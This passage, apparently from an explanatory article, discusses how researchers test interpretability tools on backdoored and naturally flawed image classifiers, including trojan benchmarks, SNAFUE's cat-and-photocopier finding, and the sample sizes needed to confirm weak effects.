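Guided backpropagation appears good or useless depending on which network LPIPS uses, even though its visualizations don't change. Caricatures ranked first with all three networks.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether anomaly scores were higher for pictures that an abnormal network handles wrongly. They report the probability that such a picture scores higher than a normal one, which is 50% for guessing. The saliency methods reached at least 94% on every backdoored network. But across all methods and flaws, 54% of the results were between 40% and 60%, a range that chance could easily produce.

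Denain and Steinhardt designed both tests to be easy, so they consider a failure much more informative than a success. In practice, an engineer may have no normal networks for comparison, and has to think of the pictures that cause trouble before testing them.

### Flaws without an answer key

A naturally occurring flaw has no known trigger, so researchers cannot check an interpretation against one to see whether it is "causally correct", as the organisers of the 2024 contest put it. They also cannot write a multiple-choice question about the flaw, because nobody knows which option is right, or whether any is. Whatever a person or a program sees in the images is therefore a hypothesis that researchers have to test on the classifier.

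SNAFUE found that pictures of cats can make a classifier label photocopiers as printers. To test whether the cats cause the error, a researcher would paste photographs of cats that SNAFUE had not selected into pictures of photocopiers, using dogs and grey squares as controls. If cats raised the share of "printer" labels by 40 percentage points and dogs raised it by 38, "cats" would be too narrow a description of the flaw. If neither cats nor dogs had any effect, the cause would probably be something else in SNAFUE's pictures.

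Casper and colleagues caution that natural flaws may be harder to find than trojans, and their results fit this. The patch trojans work on more than 90% of pictures, while few natural patches reached 50% after screening in the ResNet-18 without trojans. The comparison is rough because the networks and patches differ, but success on the trojan benchmark may well overstate how well a tool would do on an ordinary classifier.

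The direct test is also less decisive when the effect is weak. A handful of pictures can reveal a trigger that works 95% of the time. But if cats raised the share of photocopiers labelled "printer" only from 3% to 8%, a researcher would need about 160 photocopier pictures with a cat and 160 without for the difference to reach two standard errors. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures of each class, so the researcher would have to find more photocopiers before ruling out an effect of the cats.
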